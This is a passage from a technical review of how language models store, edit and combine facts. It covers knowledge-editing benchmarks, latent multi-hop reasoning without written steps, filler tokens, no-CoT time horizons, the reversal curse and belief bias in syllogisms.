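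Eight colleagues of the researchers then each spent about 19 minutes correcting TeachMe on five questions, and its average score on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. The researchers had chosen questions that depended on just five facts and were difficult for TeachMe, so larger gains were possible than in everyday use.

Most of the remaining errors came from failing to retrieve the right correction. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 failures from the simulation. In 54% of them, the right fact was in the memory but the search missed it, and in another 24% nobody had supplied it. Bad reasoning with a retrieved fact caused 12%, and the other 10% came from scoring the argument for a wrong answer higher. Irrelevant corrections could also cause errors. For example, a sentence about animals navigating by magnetic patterns led TeachMe to the false conclusion that penguins have gills.

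### Changing the stored facts

Knowledge editing tries to replace one fact stored in a model's parameters without retraining the whole model. The model would then not need to search for the correction. ROME finds a layer where the model appears to store the fact and makes a small change to that layer's parameters. MEMIT spreads many such changes over several layers, and MEND trains a second network to calculate the change.

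*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model given these edits also changes its answers to questions that depend on them. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the model should also change its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is. Many of the test edits are deliberately false. In one problem, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. Watt worked for that university, so the employer of WALL-E's creator is now headquartered in Beijing.

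The table shows the results, in percent, for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Each question chains two to four facts, at least one of which the researchers edited.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
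| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J could repeat almost every new fact but could rarely use one. Zhong and colleagues then built MeLLo, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and stores the edits as sentences. MeLLo splits each question into simpler ones and has the model answer each from its own knowledge. It then retrieves the most relevant edit and has the model replace its answer if the two conflict. With MeLLo, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions correctly. The stronger GPT-3.5 reached 52.1%, but only 30.9% when MeLLo stored the edits for all 3,000 questions at once, so MeLLo had a search problem similar to TeachMe's. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) develops this general approach by training a model to pick out the relevant edit and reason from it in written steps.

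*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests more kinds of consequence with a benchmark called RippleEdits. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then list Prince as Nicholas's sibling too. It should also take Nicholas into account when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings, about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, or about Prince's siblings when the question uses his full name. It should still list Tyka as his sister, and its answer about who his mother is should not change.

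Editing a model's parameters gave average scores of 38% to 66% across these six kinds of test, depending on the model and method. Starting the input with a sentence such as "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been a sibling of Prince" worked better. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. GPT-3 averaged 78% to 90% this way on the benchmark's three sets of edits.

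However, GPT-3 scored only 33%, 69% and 31% on the purely logical consequences, such as Prince being Nicholas's sibling. For 49% of a sample of these questions, it replied that the answer was unknown. Current models reason much more reliably from stated premises, as Bao and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though on a different kind of problem.

RippleEdits scores cover only edits that a model repeats correctly. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that scores for different methods can therefore come from different sets of edits. This makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. The restriction also means that the failures are not just cases where the edit itself failed.

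These studies support a limited version of the hope behind Leap-of-Thought. While a correction is in the input, a model's answers reflect many of its consequences. The main practical difficulty is getting the correction into the input.

### Why the input works better

The editing studies compare very different techniques. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, by Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, makes a cleaner comparison by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either as input or as fine-tuning data. The material covers 110 real categories of animals and objects, but invented words replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives so that the model can't rely on earlier knowledge. For example, "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" become "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony". As in the whale question, the model has to combine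 the two facts, in this case to conclude that gruds are rony.

Overall, the model generalised better when the facts were in its input than when it was fine-tuned on them. The difference was clear on chained inferences and on reversed relations, where fine-tuned models are known to fail. But the model did poorly with either method when the only fact about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

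Fine-tuning rewards a model for producing certain words after certain others. In a test with fictional celebrities, the fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the question. When the facts are in its input, the model can work out a consequence when asked. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the consequences are implicit in the training text and that extra computation makes them accessible.

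Their remedy was therefore to prompt a model with the training documents, have it write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, and add these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model improved on almost every test and often did better than the model with the original facts in its input. The method requires extra computation before training and covers only the consequences that the model writes down.

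Putting the facts in the input did not always work better than fine-tuning the model on them. With a smaller version of Gemini, ordinary fine-tuning did better on some tests, including the chained inferences. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the facts in the input much less useful. All these models belong to one family from 2024, and none was a reasoning model.

### Editing results from 2026

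Newer work still finds a gap between storing a fact and using it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found that models memorised new facts almost perfectly after a few passes through the training data, but their accuracy on questions that chained those facts stayed at or below 61%. Larger models did not close the gap. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that two models trained identically on the same new facts can differ in which forms of question they can answer, depending on the forms they practised earlier.

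Edited models may fail at multi-hop questions partly because of the layer in which an edit puts the fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) explains that the model can't chain two facts if the fact for the second hop is in an earlier layer than the fact for the first. Writing copies of a fact into several layers improved multi-hop answers considerably, but made the model somewhat less accurate on unrelated facts and its text somewhat less natural.

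Another approach edits related facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a score 9.4% higher than the best earlier method on 200 MQuAKE problems. The measure was lenient, since the model only had to assign a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The method also received the other edited facts in each chain, so it did not have to identify which facts were related.

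*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives the most detailed diagnosis. Suppose we fine-tune a model to say that a woman is a citizen of Japan. It can then name her country, but it tends to get that country's head of state wrong, sometimes answering "Japan" again. Shi argues that fine-tuning has taught the model a word to say, while the second hop, from Japan to its head of state, needs Japan to appear as an entity in the network's middle layers.

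To test this, Shi replaced the network's activity for "her country" with the unedited model's activity when it reads about Japan. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. The second hop therefore still worked when given the right intermediate answer.

Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, adds this requirement to the training penalty:

penalty = wording + *w*(reading + neighbours)

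reading = ‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖²

The wording term is the ordinary fine-tuning penalty. In the reading term, *h* is the edited model's activity at a chosen layer for a phrase such as "her country of citizenship", and *e* is the original model's activity at that layer when given "This is about Japan". The reading term is zero when *h* and *e* match. The neighbours term keeps the activity for other people's countries unchanged. The weight *w*, which Shi set to 3, controls how much the two added terms count.

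The next table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, in that order. The two-hop questions ask for a fact about the newly stored entity, and the models answered without writing out steps. The last column shows the percentage of facts of the same type about other subjects that each model knew before the edit and still got right afterward.

| Method | Two-hop questions | Neighbouring facts kept |
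|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54, 51, 52 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30, 30, 30 | 42, 26, 33 |
| CaKE, fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 27, 34, 31 | 39, 25, 31 |
| LEGIBLE | 71, 62, 63 | 66, 46, 62 |

CaKE adds practice questions that another language model writes for each edit. On these questions it did no better than plain fine-tuning, which supports Shi's claim that models don't fail for lack of practice at reasoning. LEGIBLE used no multi-hop examples, yet the model reached two-hop answers from its edited facts more often than from its original ones. LEGIBLE also worked in a 14-billion-parameter model, scoring 78% compared with 38% for plain fine-tuning.

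In 241 of the 300 MQuAKE problems that Shi used for Qwen2.5, the answer is the newly stored entity itself. Plain fine-tuning gets between 81% and 89% of such questions right, because the model only has to produce the word it was trained on. A high overall score on such a set, including one from older work, can therefore hide a failure to use the new fact in further reasoning.

LEGIBLE edits still have serious side effects. After an edit, Qwen2.5-7B lost about a third of the neighbouring facts it had known, and Llama-3-8B lost more than half. Models edited with AlphaEdit, a method that changes early layers while protecting other knowledge, kept at least 93% of these facts and answered 46% to 53% of the two-hop questions. But when a question described the edited subject instead of naming it, their success rate fell to 2% to 12%.

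## Tests of combining facts without written steps

A model that writes out its reasoning can split a two-hop question into two simple ones. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it can write that John Lennon performed the song, and then it only has to recall whom Lennon married. A model that must answer immediately has to identify Lennon, the bridge entity, and recall Yoko Ono without writing the first step down, which is called latent reasoning. Tests that demand an immediate answer therefore measure how much inference a model can do in a single pass through its fixed stack of layers.

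A right answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono appear together in many texts, so the model could have learned that association directly. Much of the work on these tests has gone into ruling out such shortcuts.

### Early tests and their shortcuts

One way to rule out shortcuts is to control all of the model's training data. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained BERT from scratch on facts about invented entities. Each training set illustrated one logical rule and included 90% of the conclusions that followed from it. They tested BERT on the other 10% without repeating the premises, so it had to rely on what it had stored during training. The examples in the table replace the invented words with ordinary ones.

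| Rule | Example | New conclusions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack is married to Michelle, so Michelle is married to Barack | 98.40 |
| Equivalence | A bird can fly, so a bird is able to fly | 98.28 |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.21 |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 80.53 |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.54 |
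| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01 |

Composition is the only rule here that requires chaining two facts. BERT memorised almost all the composed facts in its training set but derived practically none of the new ones. Precision rose as high as 76% when the entities came in groups of ten whose members all had the same relations. But BERT could then have inferred an answer from similar conclusions about other members of the same groups, without chaining two facts.

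Ofir Press and colleagues studied facts that models had learned from ordinary text and called the failure to combine them the compositionality gap. The gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it can answer both underlying questions. If a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 60 of them correctly, its gap is 40%. Press and colleagues found a significant gap in several models.

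The questions linked celebrities to facts such as the calling code of their country of birth. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that for 85% of these questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document in a large public corpus. A model could have learned many of the answers as direct associations, so the true gap may have been larger than the measured one.

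Yang and colleagues built a stricter test of 7,232 questions. In their example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United States" because it associates Johansson with that country, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries. To prevent the association, they kept only questions whose starting name and answer never appeared in the same document in a collection of 4.8 billion. To catch guesses, they also asked each question without the name and excluded it if the model still got it right. They then scored each model only on questions for which it knew both facts. The table gives the percentage of correct immediate answers.

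| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Year | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| All types | 8.4 | 7.6 |

GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall when it could write out its steps. The low overall scores for immediate answers mostly reflect the make-up of the test, because the bridge is a year in 6,975 of the questions and a country in only 166. But accuracy does differ between countries and years, and a general inability to chain facts can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues speculate that facts about a country appear together in training data more often than facts about a year. On a comparison set with the same kinds of question but no protection against shortcuts, models scored about three times as high.

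Yang and colleagues also examined OLMo 7B, a small model whose entire training text is public, so they could confirm that the starting name and the answer had never occurred in the same training sequence. OLMo got both underlying facts right at some point in training for 110 usable questions, and it answered 13 of those questions correctly at some point. In 12 of the 13 cases, it learned the single facts before the two-hop answer, as one would expect if it was combining them.

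### Facts learned in fine-tuning

Filtering reduces the risk of shortcuts, but teaching a model facts that exist nowhere else removes that risk more reliably. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on fictional marriages and birthplaces. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then ask the model where Russ's spouse was born.

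There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to encourage the models to learn to combine facts. The other 243 served as the test. The models recalled the single facts and usually combined them correctly in writing, but did no better than chance when they answered without written steps. Balesni and colleagues could measure the probability of answers in two of the models, and both assigned the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

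Some of these failures could occur because the model stores the second fact in earlier layers than the first, which can also make knowledge edits fail. But if the order were random and this were the only problem, about half the chains should still work. Balesni and colleagues trained the first-hop facts into earlier layers and the second-hop facts into later ones, and accuracy stayed at chance. Extra training to make the bridge entity appear in the middle layers did not help either.

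Llama 3 8B did have some success when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. The result for shared documents is less convincing evidence of reasoning, because training can link Russ and Showing directly when they occur in the same document.

The clearest positive result came from an experiment that paired newly taught facts with facts from pre-training. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, and then asked who created that language. The model had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the pre-training facts about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. No text links the fictional people to these answers, so the model must have combined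 the facts.

Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why models can combine an invented fact with one from pre-training but not with another invented fact. Possibly, the model can represent Scala in a form that the second hop can use, but perhaps not a character that appeared only in fine-tuning. This would fit Shi's later editing experiments. Whatever the cause, failure on newly taught facts does not imply failure on facts from pre-training.

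### The state of the art in January 2026

By January 2026, the best models could chain facts from pre-training much more often. One set of questions linked facts through numbers, for example by asking which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Other questions used a number to pick out the winner of an award in a certain year, or the US state that joined the union in a certain position. Three-hop questions asked for one more fact, such as the winner's birthday or the state's flower. The start and end of such a chain have no natural connection, so a model is unlikely to have learned a direct association between them. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

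The table gives the percentage of immediate answers that were correct. The "filler" columns show the results when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 (2023) reached only 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, and no model did much better than chance on four. Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models were not always better.

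The Gemini scores are less certain than the Claude scores because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. The test supplied the beginning of the model's reply to make it answer immediately, and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. The service that relayed the replies may sometimes have left out reasoning that Gemini did, which would inflate the scores, though this seems unlikely. The unusual format could also have lowered the scores.

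These models did much worse when one step depended on the result of another than when they could look up facts in parallel. Opus 4.5 correctly added two stored numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled a similar sum, it succeeded only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped from 89.0% on the first task to 36.0% on the second. A network can recall both numbers in the same layers, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum.

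Recall of the individual facts also affected accuracy. On two-hop questions about a selection of better-known facts, Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, although Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 60% to 53%.

### Filler tokens

Counting to 300 gives a model no information about atomic numbers, but it can still improve answers because the filler tokens give the network extra positions for intermediate work. The position that produces the answer can then use the results through attention. Filler tokens add positions but no layers, like the blank tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for searching graphs.

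*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than without them, but leaves open whether larger models would. In December 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that newer models did benefit. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately, filler tokens raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%.

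Opus 4.5 still scored 50.4% when the prompt did not explain the filler, and 51.1% when it described the numbers as distractors. This suggests that the filler did more than make the prompt look like one that calls for a careful answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (ICML 2026) gives more direct evidence from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When the researchers copied the network's stored activity at the filler positions from one question to another, the answers changed accordingly, so those positions held information that determined the answer.

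Repeating the question several times helps about as much as filler, probably because the network can process the second copy with the whole question already available.

### Time horizons

Two-hop questions test one narrow skill. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and 18 co-authors tried to measure reasoning without a chain of thought ("no-CoT") more broadly. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge and several other areas.

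They estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pen and paper, and modelled the chance of success as a curve that falls as this time increases. Such a curve has the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time and *b* controls how steeply success falls. The time horizon is *h*, because at *t* = *h* the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to solve each question. By that measure, GPT-5.5's immediate answers replaced about 1,500 tokens of written reasoning, and this figure had doubled every 437 days.

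GPT-5.5 had a horizon of three minutes, but it could not necessarily do in one pass everything a person can do in that time. Some of the questions tested recall, which may take a person a while but a model hardly any work. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for some benchmarks. The trend over seven years, which did not last, is more informative than the number of minutes.

### GPT-6 Astra

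OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went well beyond the trend in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes, based only on mathematics. At the earlier rate of growth, going from GPT-5.5's three minutes to 30 would have taken more than three years.

The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in this run, which left few questions hard enough to locate the point where it fails half the time. Its gains were especially clear on tasks that require steps in sequence, such as looking up a chain of entries.

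A smaller set of new questions shows the improvement more concretely. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one Belgrade's international airport is named after. Harder versions replace "Belgrade" with a description from which the model must first identify the city. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 20 or 50 attempts by Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

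| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Einstein's birthplace is a well-known fact, so the fall from 62% to 20% probably comes from the extra hop rather than a failure to recall it. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions. Astra's limit seems to be about four or five hops when some facts are rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

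The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. OpenAI's system also reported zero reasoning tokens. But the test was informal, and its few questions may not be typical.

The cause of the jump is unclear. Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, like the looped transformers in the theoretical work. After the first hop, such a network can run its early layers again and use facts stored there. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent in general. This explanation is hard to assess without knowing what changed inside the network.

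### Two hops over stated facts in smaller models

Smaller models, by contrast, failed in one study. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens of text. He released the results in 2025 and the full write-up in November 2026. The models include ordinary transformers and three designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory.

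The prompt supplies all the facts, so the model needs no stored ones. It gives three people's birth years, as in "Ann was born in 1987", and then links three other people to them, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than guessing, at about 50%. A model that worked out a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score. Most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. All the other models stayed within five points of guessing, even without the extra text. The models could read birth years from the prompt, since they scored at least 99.1% when a similarly short prompt stated the year directly. A 32-layer transformer has many more layers than two lookups require,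 so these models had failed to learn a skill their design allows.

This is consistent with the results for Gemini and Astra. Claude Opus 4.5 could do a similar task when the prompt contained a table of all the facts for each hop. When the problem and tables were repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The skill therefore seems to come with larger models or more training, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may learn it.

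Besides size, the amount and kind of training probably matter. Llama 3.1 8B is no bigger than Allen-Zhu's largest models but was trained on about 15 times as much text. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pre-training, whereas Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had further training that included reasoning. Prompts for the larger models also differed, often including worked examples, repeated questions or filler. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

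### The reversal curse

A model also can't complete a chain of facts if it can follow one of the links only in the opposite direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models which learn "A is B" often can't answer when the question gives B and asks for A. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. Some facts always had the name first, and others the description. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the largest GPT-3.

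| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When a person's name had always come before their description in training, models given the description found the right name no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help. The models could easily reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so they did not lack the rule for reversing facts.

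Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. It identified celebrities' parents 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent from one of these pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama models without any such training were also worse at naming the child from the parent.

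Swapping the subject and object of a fact is not always a valid inference. A whale is a mammal, but a mammal need not be a whale. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by the correct inverse of a relation, such as "parent of" for "child of". A model that reverses everything is also wrong. In the experiments of Kassner and colleagues, BERT made this mistake by treating nearly every relation as symmetric. Even after they added relations that were plainly not symmetric, BERT recognised only 14.85% of the new test facts as not symmetric.

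### Why training in one direction is not enough

Next-token training explains much of the reversal curse. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" makes the film title more probable after the name. The model isn't trained to predict the name after the title, so the name doesn't become more probable there. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer whose associations form a table of numbers. Training on facts in one direction fills in the entries for that direction and leaves the reverse entries at zero, so the right name gets exactly the same score as the wrong ones, much as Berglund and colleagues had observed.

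Models trained to fill in blanks do better, since the blank can fall on the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model of this kind, scored about 80% on a reversal test, while Llama scored 0%.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) showed that two models learned to answer reverse questions only when training required them to predict the names that were the answers. They trained BERT to fill in blanks in facts about fictional celebrities. They also trained Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary next-token model, to complete facts after seeing a copy with words blanked out. BERT answered 86.4% of the reverse questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%. Both scored 0% when the blanks never covered the names.

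Even the successful models may not have learned that the two directions express one fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the network's activity for a fact was far from its activity for the reversed fact, with no consistent linear relation between them. This suggests that the models stored the two directions separately, though the test could have missed a more complicated relation.

Training on more text therefore removes the problem only for facts that the text states in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that most facts are rare, so many appear in only one order even in an internet-sized corpus. They trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

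### Facts that models store but cannot recall

The reversal curse is much milder in recent models but still measurable. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The study counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply the answer after reading the original passage up to that point. It counted the fact as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

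GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without written reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. The failures were concentrated among rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most popular, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

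For facts it had stored, GPT-5 did better in the original direction (82.9%) than in reverse (74%). Written reasoning reduced this gap from about nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse.

This conclusion is too strong, because a multiple-choice question includes the correct name among its options. A model could check whether "Oasis" leads to "the Boardwalk", which only requires recalling the fact in its original direction. Written reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model list several bands and check each. The results are therefore equally consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' picture of two separate entries and with a single fact that is hard to retrieve.

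The evidence that models have stored facts they can't recall is stronger. In models designed to reason, written reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled, and at most a fifth of the facts that did not count as stored. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested recall by supplying the first token of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this hint recovered 59.9% of the answers that written reasoning could recover and 26.6% of the others. A first token rules out most wrong answers, so some of the successes must be better guesses, but guessing alone does not easily explain the difference between the two rates.

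These findings also make the compositionality gap harder to interpret. Two-hop tests count a fact as known if the model can answer a direct question about it, but the model may still be unable to recall that fact when the cue is a bridge entity it has worked out internally. Part of the gap could therefore be a failure to recall the second fact, which would help explain why Opus 4 did so much better with better-known facts.

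## Tests where the logic of an argument conflicts with prior knowledge

Stored knowledge can also interfere with reasoning. A model that has learned that whales have belly buttons may still answer that they do after a user writes "Suppose that mammals have no belly buttons". Most tests would miss this failure because their conclusions match the model's stored knowledge, so the model can answer correctly without using the premises. Researchers therefore use arguments in which logic and common knowledge support different answers. These tests provide the most direct evidence on control, because the model has to follow the premises to answer correctly.

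Belief bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. Papers on language models usually call it the content effect. The standard test varies the validity and believability of syllogisms independently, which produces four kinds of argument. The examples in the table come from Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*.

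| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All cats are animals. Luna is a cat. So Luna is an animal. | All birds can swim. Eagles are birds. So eagles can swim. |
| Invalid | All dogs have fur. Some pets have fur. So some pets are dogs. | All rocks are soft. All clouds are soft. So rocks are clouds. |

The argument about eagles has the same form as the one about Luna but starts from a false premise. The argument about pets is invalid because the furry pets might all be cats, even though some pets really are dogs. A model that judged only whether the conclusion was true would be right about Luna and the rocks and wrong about the eagles and the pets, scoring 50%. A model that judged only the form would do equally well on all four kinds, so differences in accuracy between the kinds measure the influence of prior knowledge.

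### Belief bias in people and early models

In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard ran the best-known experiment of this kind on people. Participants accepted 89% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of those with unbelievable ones. They also accepted 71% of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, compared with 10% when it wasn't.

Content also matters in a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose A and 4, or A alone. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult. In that version,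 they readily check the beer drinker and the child.

*oLMpics* (2019), by Talmor and three colleagues, reported an early sign of something similar in language models. They had RoBERTa compare two people's ages, and it succeeded only when the ages were in the usual human range. Comparing 150 with 160 takes the same rule as comparing 50 with 60, so RoBERTa had not learned a general way to compare numbers.

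Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared language models with people in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, first released in 2022. They used syllogisms, the Wason task and questions about whether one statement follows from another. Like people, the models were more accurate when the content supported the logic. But the larger models did much better than people on the Wason task and made different errors.

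Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues (2024) compared the conclusions that people and Google's PaLM 2 models draw from pairs of premises. The larger models were more logical than both the smaller models and people. But even the largest made systematic errors, including some of the fallacies that people commit with confidence. Its answers also depended on the order in which the premises named the categories, which does not affect validity. Akinfaderin and Diallo point out in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) that this bias is distinct from a content effect. A model could therefore ignore believability completely and still change its answers in response to other irrelevant details.

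### Direct answers and written steps

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from sets of related terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines", and covered all 64 types of syllogism with both believable and unbelievable conclusions. Their measure is the average advantage that a model gets when belief and logic agree:

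content effect = ½[(*A*(valid, believable) − *A*(valid, unbelievable)) + (*A*(invalid, unbelievable) − *A*(invalid, believable))]

Here *A* is accuracy on one kind of argument. The effect is zero if believability makes no difference and 100 points if it determines every answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models and the 1983 results for people, converted to the same form.

| | People, 1983 | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, written steps | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, written steps |
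|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 89 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 56 | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 29 | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 90 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Content effect (points) | 47 | 34.8 | 9.6 | 21.3 | 1.4 |

When the models answered directly, they rejected about two in five valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Writing out steps first removed most of this error and significantly reduced the content effect across the ten models. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the effect to the models representing validity and truth in similar ways internally. The pattern is the same as in the 1983 experiment with people, but the exact sizes are not comparable because the people judged different arguments under different conditions.

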